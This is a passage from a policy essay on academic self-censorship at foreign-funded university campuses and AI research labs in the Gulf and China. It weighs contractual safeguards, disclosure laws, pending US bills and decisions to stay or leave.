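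Only the researchers can say why they dropped a project, so an investigator needs to interview them confidentially. Specific questions work best. She should ask about the last project each person gave up, including what question it addressed, how far it had got, and who else knew about it. She should then ask whether the person would have continued if the grants had stayed the same but nobody could be punished. A yes points to self-censorship. Old proposals, emails and unsent data requests can support an account that would otherwise rest on memory.

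It is safest to interview people who have left the country, and to store the notes outside it without names. A dozen such interviews wouldn't show how common self-censorship is, but if several former colleagues separately described dropping the same kind of project and still had the drafts, that would be better evidence of self-censorship than any gap in the lab's publications.

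## Choosing safeguards, or declining the money

Interviews and paper counts can reveal self-censorship only after it has happened, but a university can act earlier. It has the most bargaining power before it signs anything, when walking away would strand no students or staff. Ross (2017) writes in *Repressive Tolerance Revamped?* that George Washington University dropped a plan for a campus in China, and Bryn Mawr College dropped one in Abu Dhabi, mainly because their professors objected. Ross is the NYU professor whom the UAE barred in 2015, so he is partly writing about his own case.

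### Before signing

Publishing the framework agreement lets staff check what their managers tell them about the funder's powers. GAO's *China* (2019) covers 90 agreements for Confucius Institutes, the language centres the Chinese government helps fund at American universities. Of these, 42 were marked as confidential, but some universities put their agreements online or shared them on request. Several people GAO interviewed wanted universities to publish the agreements.

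A published contract can still mislead if important limits appear elsewhere. Visitors to Georgetown's Doha campus receive a guide that tells them to "be cautious about spreading rumors on social media, even if they're true", according to Hidabroot's *Qatar Asked U.S. Universities to Share Oct. 7 Statements Before Publishing*. The Qatar Foundation made its "no surprises" request in a call. A university should therefore also publish its guides for staff and visitors and keep a public log of the funder's requests, though a funder that knows about the log may ask less directly.

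A guarantee of academic freedom protects researchers against the funder and the university, but it may not protect them against the state. NYU's agreement with its partner in the UAE was supposed to guarantee Ross's academic freedom and his entry to the country, but the state kept him out. Ross concludes that such promises mean little when the state can override them so easily.

The guarantee would be stronger if it specified what happens when the state interferes. For example, if the UAE refused to renew a researcher's permit, the funder could be required to pay her salary and project costs at another university until her contract ended. That wouldn't keep her in the country, but it would reduce her loss and give the funder a reason to object to the refusal. The Doha clauses that have become public include nothing like this.

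The guarantee should also cover choosing a topic, requesting data, wording a paper, publishing it and discussing it publicly. If the funder wants to check papers for patentable inventions, thirty days is enough. Even with this guarantee, a funder that approves the research budget can leave a topic unfunded. One remedy would be to set aside perhaps a tenth of the budget for projects that outside academics choose and the funder never sees in advance.

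Long notice periods protect people from a funder that stops paying after a dispute. Texas A&M's notice period in Doha was four years, whereas Georgetown's and Northwestern's may be only thirty days. But a long period can also delay a university that wants to leave after an arrest. A university would do better to ask for several years' notice from the funder and a much shorter period for itself.

A notice period gives little protection if the funder breaks the contract, so the university also needs a reserve it already holds. A lab with 20 researchers who each cost $150,000 a year would need $4.5 million to keep paying them for 18 months. The university must control the account but be unable to spend the money on other things, such as a new building. No campus discussed here is known to have such a reserve, and funders have little reason to offer one.

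### While the lab is running

If the home campus employs a researcher, she doesn't lose her job when she loses her residence permit. In the earlier model, a postdoc who would lose 100 units gave up a sensitive project once the chance of a penalty passed 2%. If a guaranteed job in New York reduced her loss to 40, she would continue until the chance passed 5%.

In 2009, the American and Canadian professors' associations called on universities to hire permanent, tenure-track staff for their overseas campuses. Ross reports that NYU Abu Dhabi largely did so, while also using visitors from universities in other rich countries. GAO studied ten American universities with Confucius Institutes and found that the institute directors were all employees of the American university. The directors reported having full control, and some had held events on subjects such as Tibet or Taiwan. But they worked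 in the United States, where China couldn't cancel their visas. Ross's secure job in New York didn't prevent him from being turned away at the airport.

National universities such as MBZUAI have no home campus. A researcher who goes to one could ask her current employer to hold her post open, but a postdoc between jobs doesn't have that option.

Outside review could address the form of self-censorship that leaves the least evidence, which is dropping a project. Whenever researchers gave up a project, they would send a short note to a reviewer in another country, who would ask whether the reason was money, data, lack of interest or fear. The reviewer would publish yearly totals and, since researchers everywhere drop projects, collect the same information from a similar department elsewhere for comparison.

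Nobody seems to have tried this, but NYU Abu Dhabi's monitoring of its construction workers' labour conditions suggests two ways it could fail. The firm that NYU chose as monitor also had a contract to build utilities on the same island. A later investigation by the company Nardello found that NYU's protections had not covered about 10,000 workers, a third of the total. A reviewer of research should have no other business with the funder, and the review should include students and short-term staff, who have the most to lose.

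This review would miss ideas that a researcher rejected before telling anyone. In a lab of ten people, even the yearly totals might identify someone, so small labs would have to pool their totals.

A confidential complaint route lets a researcher report pressure from her own manager, and managers may need one too. Joe Ura, a former professor at Texas A&M's Doha campus, alleged in a lawsuit that the university had retaliated against him. According to The Texas Tribune's *Texas A&M University to close Qatar campus*, the dispute concerned a colleague whose social media comment supporting Israel had angered students and the Qatar Foundation. Administrators told Ura not to renew her contract. She eventually kept her job, but Ura left in 2023.

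If complaints go to administrators whose budgets depend on the campus, people will expect those administrators to protect it. An elected faculty body at the home university would be a better choice to receive them. Staff would need a way to reach that body without using the campus network, and it could not restore a revoked visa.

The most direct way to avoid the host state's law is to do sensitive work elsewhere. The postdoc who wants to study police cameras could spend a year at the home campus, working on public data or on cameras in another country. No campus described here has a published scheme for this. Moving would offer limited protection to someone with relatives in the Gulf, and she could not take the Emirati police records with her.

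It could also mean that colleagues are treated less equally. Ross points out that foreign campuses in China have given their staff freedoms, such as uncensored internet access, that scholars at ordinary Chinese universities lack. If only foreigners can leave to write the difficult paper, local researchers will have no part in work about their own country.

### After an incident

Because NYU would not confirm or deny the reported deportations from Abu Dhabi in 2024, staff there had to judge their own risk from rumours. A short public notice would have let them judge it better, and might have reassured some. NYU could have reported, without naming anyone, how many people the state had detained, deported or refused entry, what had apparently prompted this, and how the university had responded.

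FIRE wants universities to explain, before a partnership begins, what they will do if their protections fail. A university may have to delay disclosing a failure while someone is in custody, because publicity could make negotiations harder. But silence isn't obviously safer, since Matthew Hedges was pardoned after sustained public pressure.

A stated threshold for leaving makes it harder for a university to get used to each new restriction. Ross describes how staff at a new campus tell themselves that it needs time to become established before they can defend controversial speech. By the time they have working committees, they have learned to hold back.

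The university might commit to stop admitting students if the state bars or deports two researchers within three years and reverses neither decision within six months. No university discussed here has published such a threshold, although administrators at three American universities in China told GAO they would have left if their conditions had not been met. The university should count every unexplained case towards the threshold, because states often cite only "security reasons" and it could otherwise avoid acting by saying it can't tell whether research was involved.

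### What disclosure laws reveal

In July 2026, CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* used the records that universities file under Section 117 of the US Higher Education Act to identify funders on US government watch lists. But the law doesn't require universities to publish their contracts.

The law's $250,000 reporting threshold matters more for a small grant than for a campus. Each of the Qatari foreign ministry's yearly payments to Georgetown's Bridge Initiative was below it, but Georgetown may still have had to report the grant because the whole contract exceeded the threshold.

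The public dashboard can't show whether a university has stopped taking money. Asbury and Agarwal complain in *The DETERRENT Act Would Hurt U.S. Interests by Chilling International Academic Collaborations* that users see a total for each country over several years and cannot sort the payments by date. Many universities that have cut ties with Qatar or Russia therefore still appear as recipients. Asbury and Agarwal work for the Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents large research universities.

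The AAU also brought the lawsuit that has stopped the Education Department from publishing more donors' names. The department had promised to keep the names private when it began collecting them about six years ago. Quinn reports that the judge, Tanya Chutkan, found that Section 117 does not require universities to identify these donors. The case continues. Readers would be able to tell from the names whether a private company with ties to a ruling family had paid for an AI lab, but not how the lab's researchers choose their topics.

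In England, the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 created a duty to report some overseas funding to the universities regulator. Ministers left that duty out when they brought the Act's main provisions into force in August 2025, though it may have taken effect since. The UK launched a Foreign Influence Registration Scheme in July 2025. People must register if a foreign state directs them to influence British politics, which an ordinary research grant would rarely involve.

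Freedom of information law may be more useful than either, because it covers English universities. Anyone can ask a university for the contract itself, though the university may withhold parts whose disclosure would damage commercial interests if the public interest favours secrecy.

### Bills before Congress

Four bills would change the American rules.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
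| DETERRENT Act (H.R. 1048, S. 1296) | Require reports of smaller sums, and a government waiver for contracts with "countries of concern" | Passed the House in March 2025 |
| No Branch Campuses in Hostile Countries Act (S. 4423, H.R. 8558) | Deny federal research awards to universities with branch campuses in eight named countries | In committee since 28 April 2026 |
| Defending American Research Act (H.R. 8559) | Deny those awards for five years to universities that take certain foreign money for security-related research, including AI | Introduced on 28 April 2026 |
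| PROTECT Act of 2026 | Stop certain foreign governments from acquiring intellectual property from American university research | Introduced on 11 February 2026 |

Of the four bills, the DETERRENT Act has gone furthest. The House passed it 241 to 169, and it was before the Senate when supporters wrote to congressional leaders in May (ISGAP's *Coalition of 26 major organizations urges Congress to pass the DETERRENT Act* (2026)). In June, members of both parties proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. According to NAICU's *House Moves National Defense Administration Act Forward*, negotiators from the two chambers were expected to settle such questions later, so the Act's fate depends on the final text of that bill. Any of the four that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its term ends, will lapse.

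The Act would lower the reporting threshold to $50,000 for most countries and to zero for countries of concern, including China. This would catch small grants that Section 117 misses. It would also make staff at some universities report gifts worth more than $480. Asbury and Agarwal warn that activists could get the staff's names through records requests and harass them. The AAU's members have a reason to object, since they would bear the cost of the new rules, but the concern is reasonable. The law could itself lead researchers to avoid certain subjects or partners. Publishing universities' contracts would reveal more about a funder's power without exposing anyone's travel expenses.

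The U.S. Senate's branch campus bill, *S. 4423* (2026), is blunter. It would require universities that want federal research money to certify that they have no branch campus in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Qatar, Russia, Turkey or Venezuela. The requirement would start within two years of the bill becoming law. The list omits the UAE and Saudi Arabia, although the Secretary of State could add other countries. Carnegie Mellon, a leading publisher of AI safety research, would have to choose between its Doha campus and its federal grants. NYU could keep its Abu Dhabi campus, but its Shanghai campus might make it ineligible for federal research money.

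The bill also defines a branch campus as one with its own "budgetary and hiring authority". If the home campus hires everyone and controls the budget, a university could argue that the law doesn't apply. The definition would then encourage home-campus control, which is one of the better safeguards, though this effect is probably unintended.

(The press release Sen. Rick Scott's office's *Sen. Rick Scott, Reps. Elise Stefanik & Josh Gottheimer Introduce Bipartisan Bills* (2026) seems to have swapped the descriptions of the two April bills. The table follows the Senate text and Fox News.)

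The bills' sponsors are mainly concerned about spying, stolen research and propaganda. None of the bills addresses whether a researcher in Doha can publish what she finds, so a university could comply with all of them and still have staff who are afraid to publish.

### Texas A&M, Northwestern and Cambridge

Texas A&M's governing board voted 7–1, without discussion, to close its 730-student Doha campus five years before the contract expired in 2033. The board cited "heightened instability" in the Middle East and said the university should focus on Texas and the United States. Ura called the first reason "thin", because the campus had opened soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had stayed open through earlier regional conflicts.

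Hend Zainal, a Qatar Foundation executive, instead blamed a disinformation campaign and complained that the board had never tried "to seek out the truth" from the foundation, according to Times Higher Education's *Texas A&M to shutter Qatar campus amid Middle East ‘instability’* (2024). In the months before the vote, ISGAP, a think tank that studies antisemitism, had alleged that Qatar was gaining ownership of weapons and nuclear research from the campus. The university's president replied that the campus did no such research. A spokesman for the university system said the allegations did not influence the decision and that discussions had begun before ISGAP made them.

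Neither side's account has much to do with academic freedom, so the closure is poor evidence that researchers were censoring themselves. It does show that a university can leave while giving its students time to finish. A published threshold would have helped here too, because the foundation would have known what it had to answer and staff what put their jobs at risk.

Northwestern's agreement ends in 2028, so it can leave then without breaking a contract. Its ongoing multi-year evaluation of whether to stay includes the House committee's findings. Outside pressure is growing. In August 2026 the Louis D. Brandeis Center, a legal advocacy group, asked the US government to investigate whether the university's ties to Qatar broke the law on registering foreign agents (Talamonti (2026), in *DOJ asked to probe Northwestern’s ties to Qatar*).

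The committee's findings, as Hidabroot summarises them, mostly concern statements about Israel and Hamas. If the evaluation covers only such statements, it will miss research that nobody started. Northwestern could ask people who have left Qatar about projects they dropped, and ask staff in Illinois the same questions. It should also choose evaluators with no stake in the result. Qatar has given the university a $15 million endowment for five professorships on its main campus, so that campus also has an interest in good relations with Qatar.

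Cambridge could withdraw most easily. The UAE was to pay £312 million towards a joint innovation institute, and Cambridge was to contribute £90 million in staff time. Internal documents listed risks including damage to the university's reputation, a "values gap", threats to academic freedom and a drift from its mission. FIRE responded that the university should at least publish the terms and let staff and students take part in the planning.

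In October 2021 Cambridge broke off the talks. Its vice-chancellor, Stephen Toope, told the student newspaper Varsity that revelations about Pegasus, the phone-hacking software, had led to the decision. The UAE's imprisonment of Hedges had not stopped the negotiations. With a written threshold, Cambridge would have had to decide in advance whether such an imprisonment should end them.

### Staying or leaving

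Supporters of engagement point first to its benefits for students. Timmy Davis, then the US ambassador to Qatar, regretted the loss of a Texas A&M campus that had produced more than 1,500 graduates and served people "who might otherwise not have access to an American education". Georgetown's interim president, Robert Groves, told Congress he was "very proud" of his university's partnership. Asbury and Agarwal argue more broadly for "open but secure engagement", saying isolation would damage American science.

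In AI, a further argument for accepting the money is that Abu Dhabi and China will build powerful models whether or not foreign safety researchers work there, and a researcher on the spot may find faults that nobody else looks for. MBZUAI's published test of Jais gives this some support, though nobody has shown that the developers fixed the model as a result.

Critics answer that the host state benefits from a famous institution's name whatever the researchers find. Mansour counts "institutional reputation" among the things Qatar buys from American universities. Hedges thought the worst part of Cambridge's plan was that the university had acknowledged the ethical problems and carried on. The administrators who sign these agreements are usually outside the host country, and FIRE, which doesn't oppose all such partnerships, notes that individual students and academics are likely to suffer the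 most serious consequences when one goes wrong.

Ross argues that the university loses the research it came to do because staff first learn to avoid talking to the local press, and the habit then spreads to discussion on campus and perhaps to the choice of research projects.

Leaving wouldn't necessarily bring that research back. If NYU closed its Abu Dhabi campus, the police would still hold the camera records, and the students would go elsewhere. The main gain might come in New York, where administrators would no longer have a campus to protect when a professor criticised the UAE. The effect also depends on why a university leaves. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the US defence department had told 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money. A researcher who drops a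 foreign partner for fear of that penalty is under pressure from the US government instead of the foreign one.

Engagement is easiest to defend where the risk is low, as in interpretability, and where the university is honest about the research it can't do. It could state publicly that its campus cannot study the local police, and that the absence of such work should not be taken as evidence of anything. This would stop the host state from using the university's name to vouch for its surveillance. The funder may well refuse to allow the statement, which would give the university a strong reason to decline the money.

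### A professor, a student and a policymaker

A tenured professor going to Abu Dhabi for two years has most of the protection she needs if her university keeps her job open. She should get that commitment in writing, along with who will pay her if the state cancels her visa. She can reasonably go if she works on robustness using public models. She should ask for the framework agreement before accepting, because she can risk annoying the lab in a way a postdoc can't.

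Protecting the researcher's colleagues is the harder problem. If she plans to write about surveillance, she should wait until she has left and write without local co-authors who would remain behind. She must then be careful not to take credit for their work. She could ask each of them privately whether they would prefer the credit or the protection of not being named.

A doctoral student on a state scholarship is in a much worse position, especially if she is a citizen of the state that pays her. Research on facial recognition by the local police has the highest risk grade of any topic considered here. Most of the safeguards would do little for her. A published contract between the university and its funder doesn't cover her scholarship, and a university with no home campus can't employ her through one. She needs to check the scholarship's repayment terms and whether it allows a long stay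 abroad.

She could study errors in public face datasets or in British police trials, and leave out her own country. That may be a good thesis, but her supervisor should tell her plainly why he recommends it and report the change to an outside reviewer, if there is one. If she is determined to study the local cameras, she should decline the scholarship and look for a place in another country. A university that wants to keep such students could set aside money for them. Supporting five students for two years at $60,000 a year each would cost $600,000, a small sum for a state-funded campus.

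A policymaker reading a state-funded lab's safety report is not personally in danger, but could approve a dangerous model. Suppose such a lab tests 100 models and correctly identifies the 30 that have a serious fault, but hides 15 of those findings out of fear. If it reports those 15 models as safe, 15 of its 85 favourable reports, or about 18%, will be wrong. If it publishes nothing about them instead, all its favourable reports will be correct, and the missing reports will all concern faulty models.

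The policymaker should ask for a list of the planned tests before the lab runs them, so that any missing results can be noticed. An independent team should repeat the most important tests. The lab has less reason to publish bad news about its own state's models than good news, so the bad news deserves more trust. The policymaker should also check what the lab counts as safe, because a model may get a high score partly by refusing to discuss politics. A policymaker deciding whether to buy face-recognition cameras should not assume that they misidentify no one just because the lab's report never mentions such cases.
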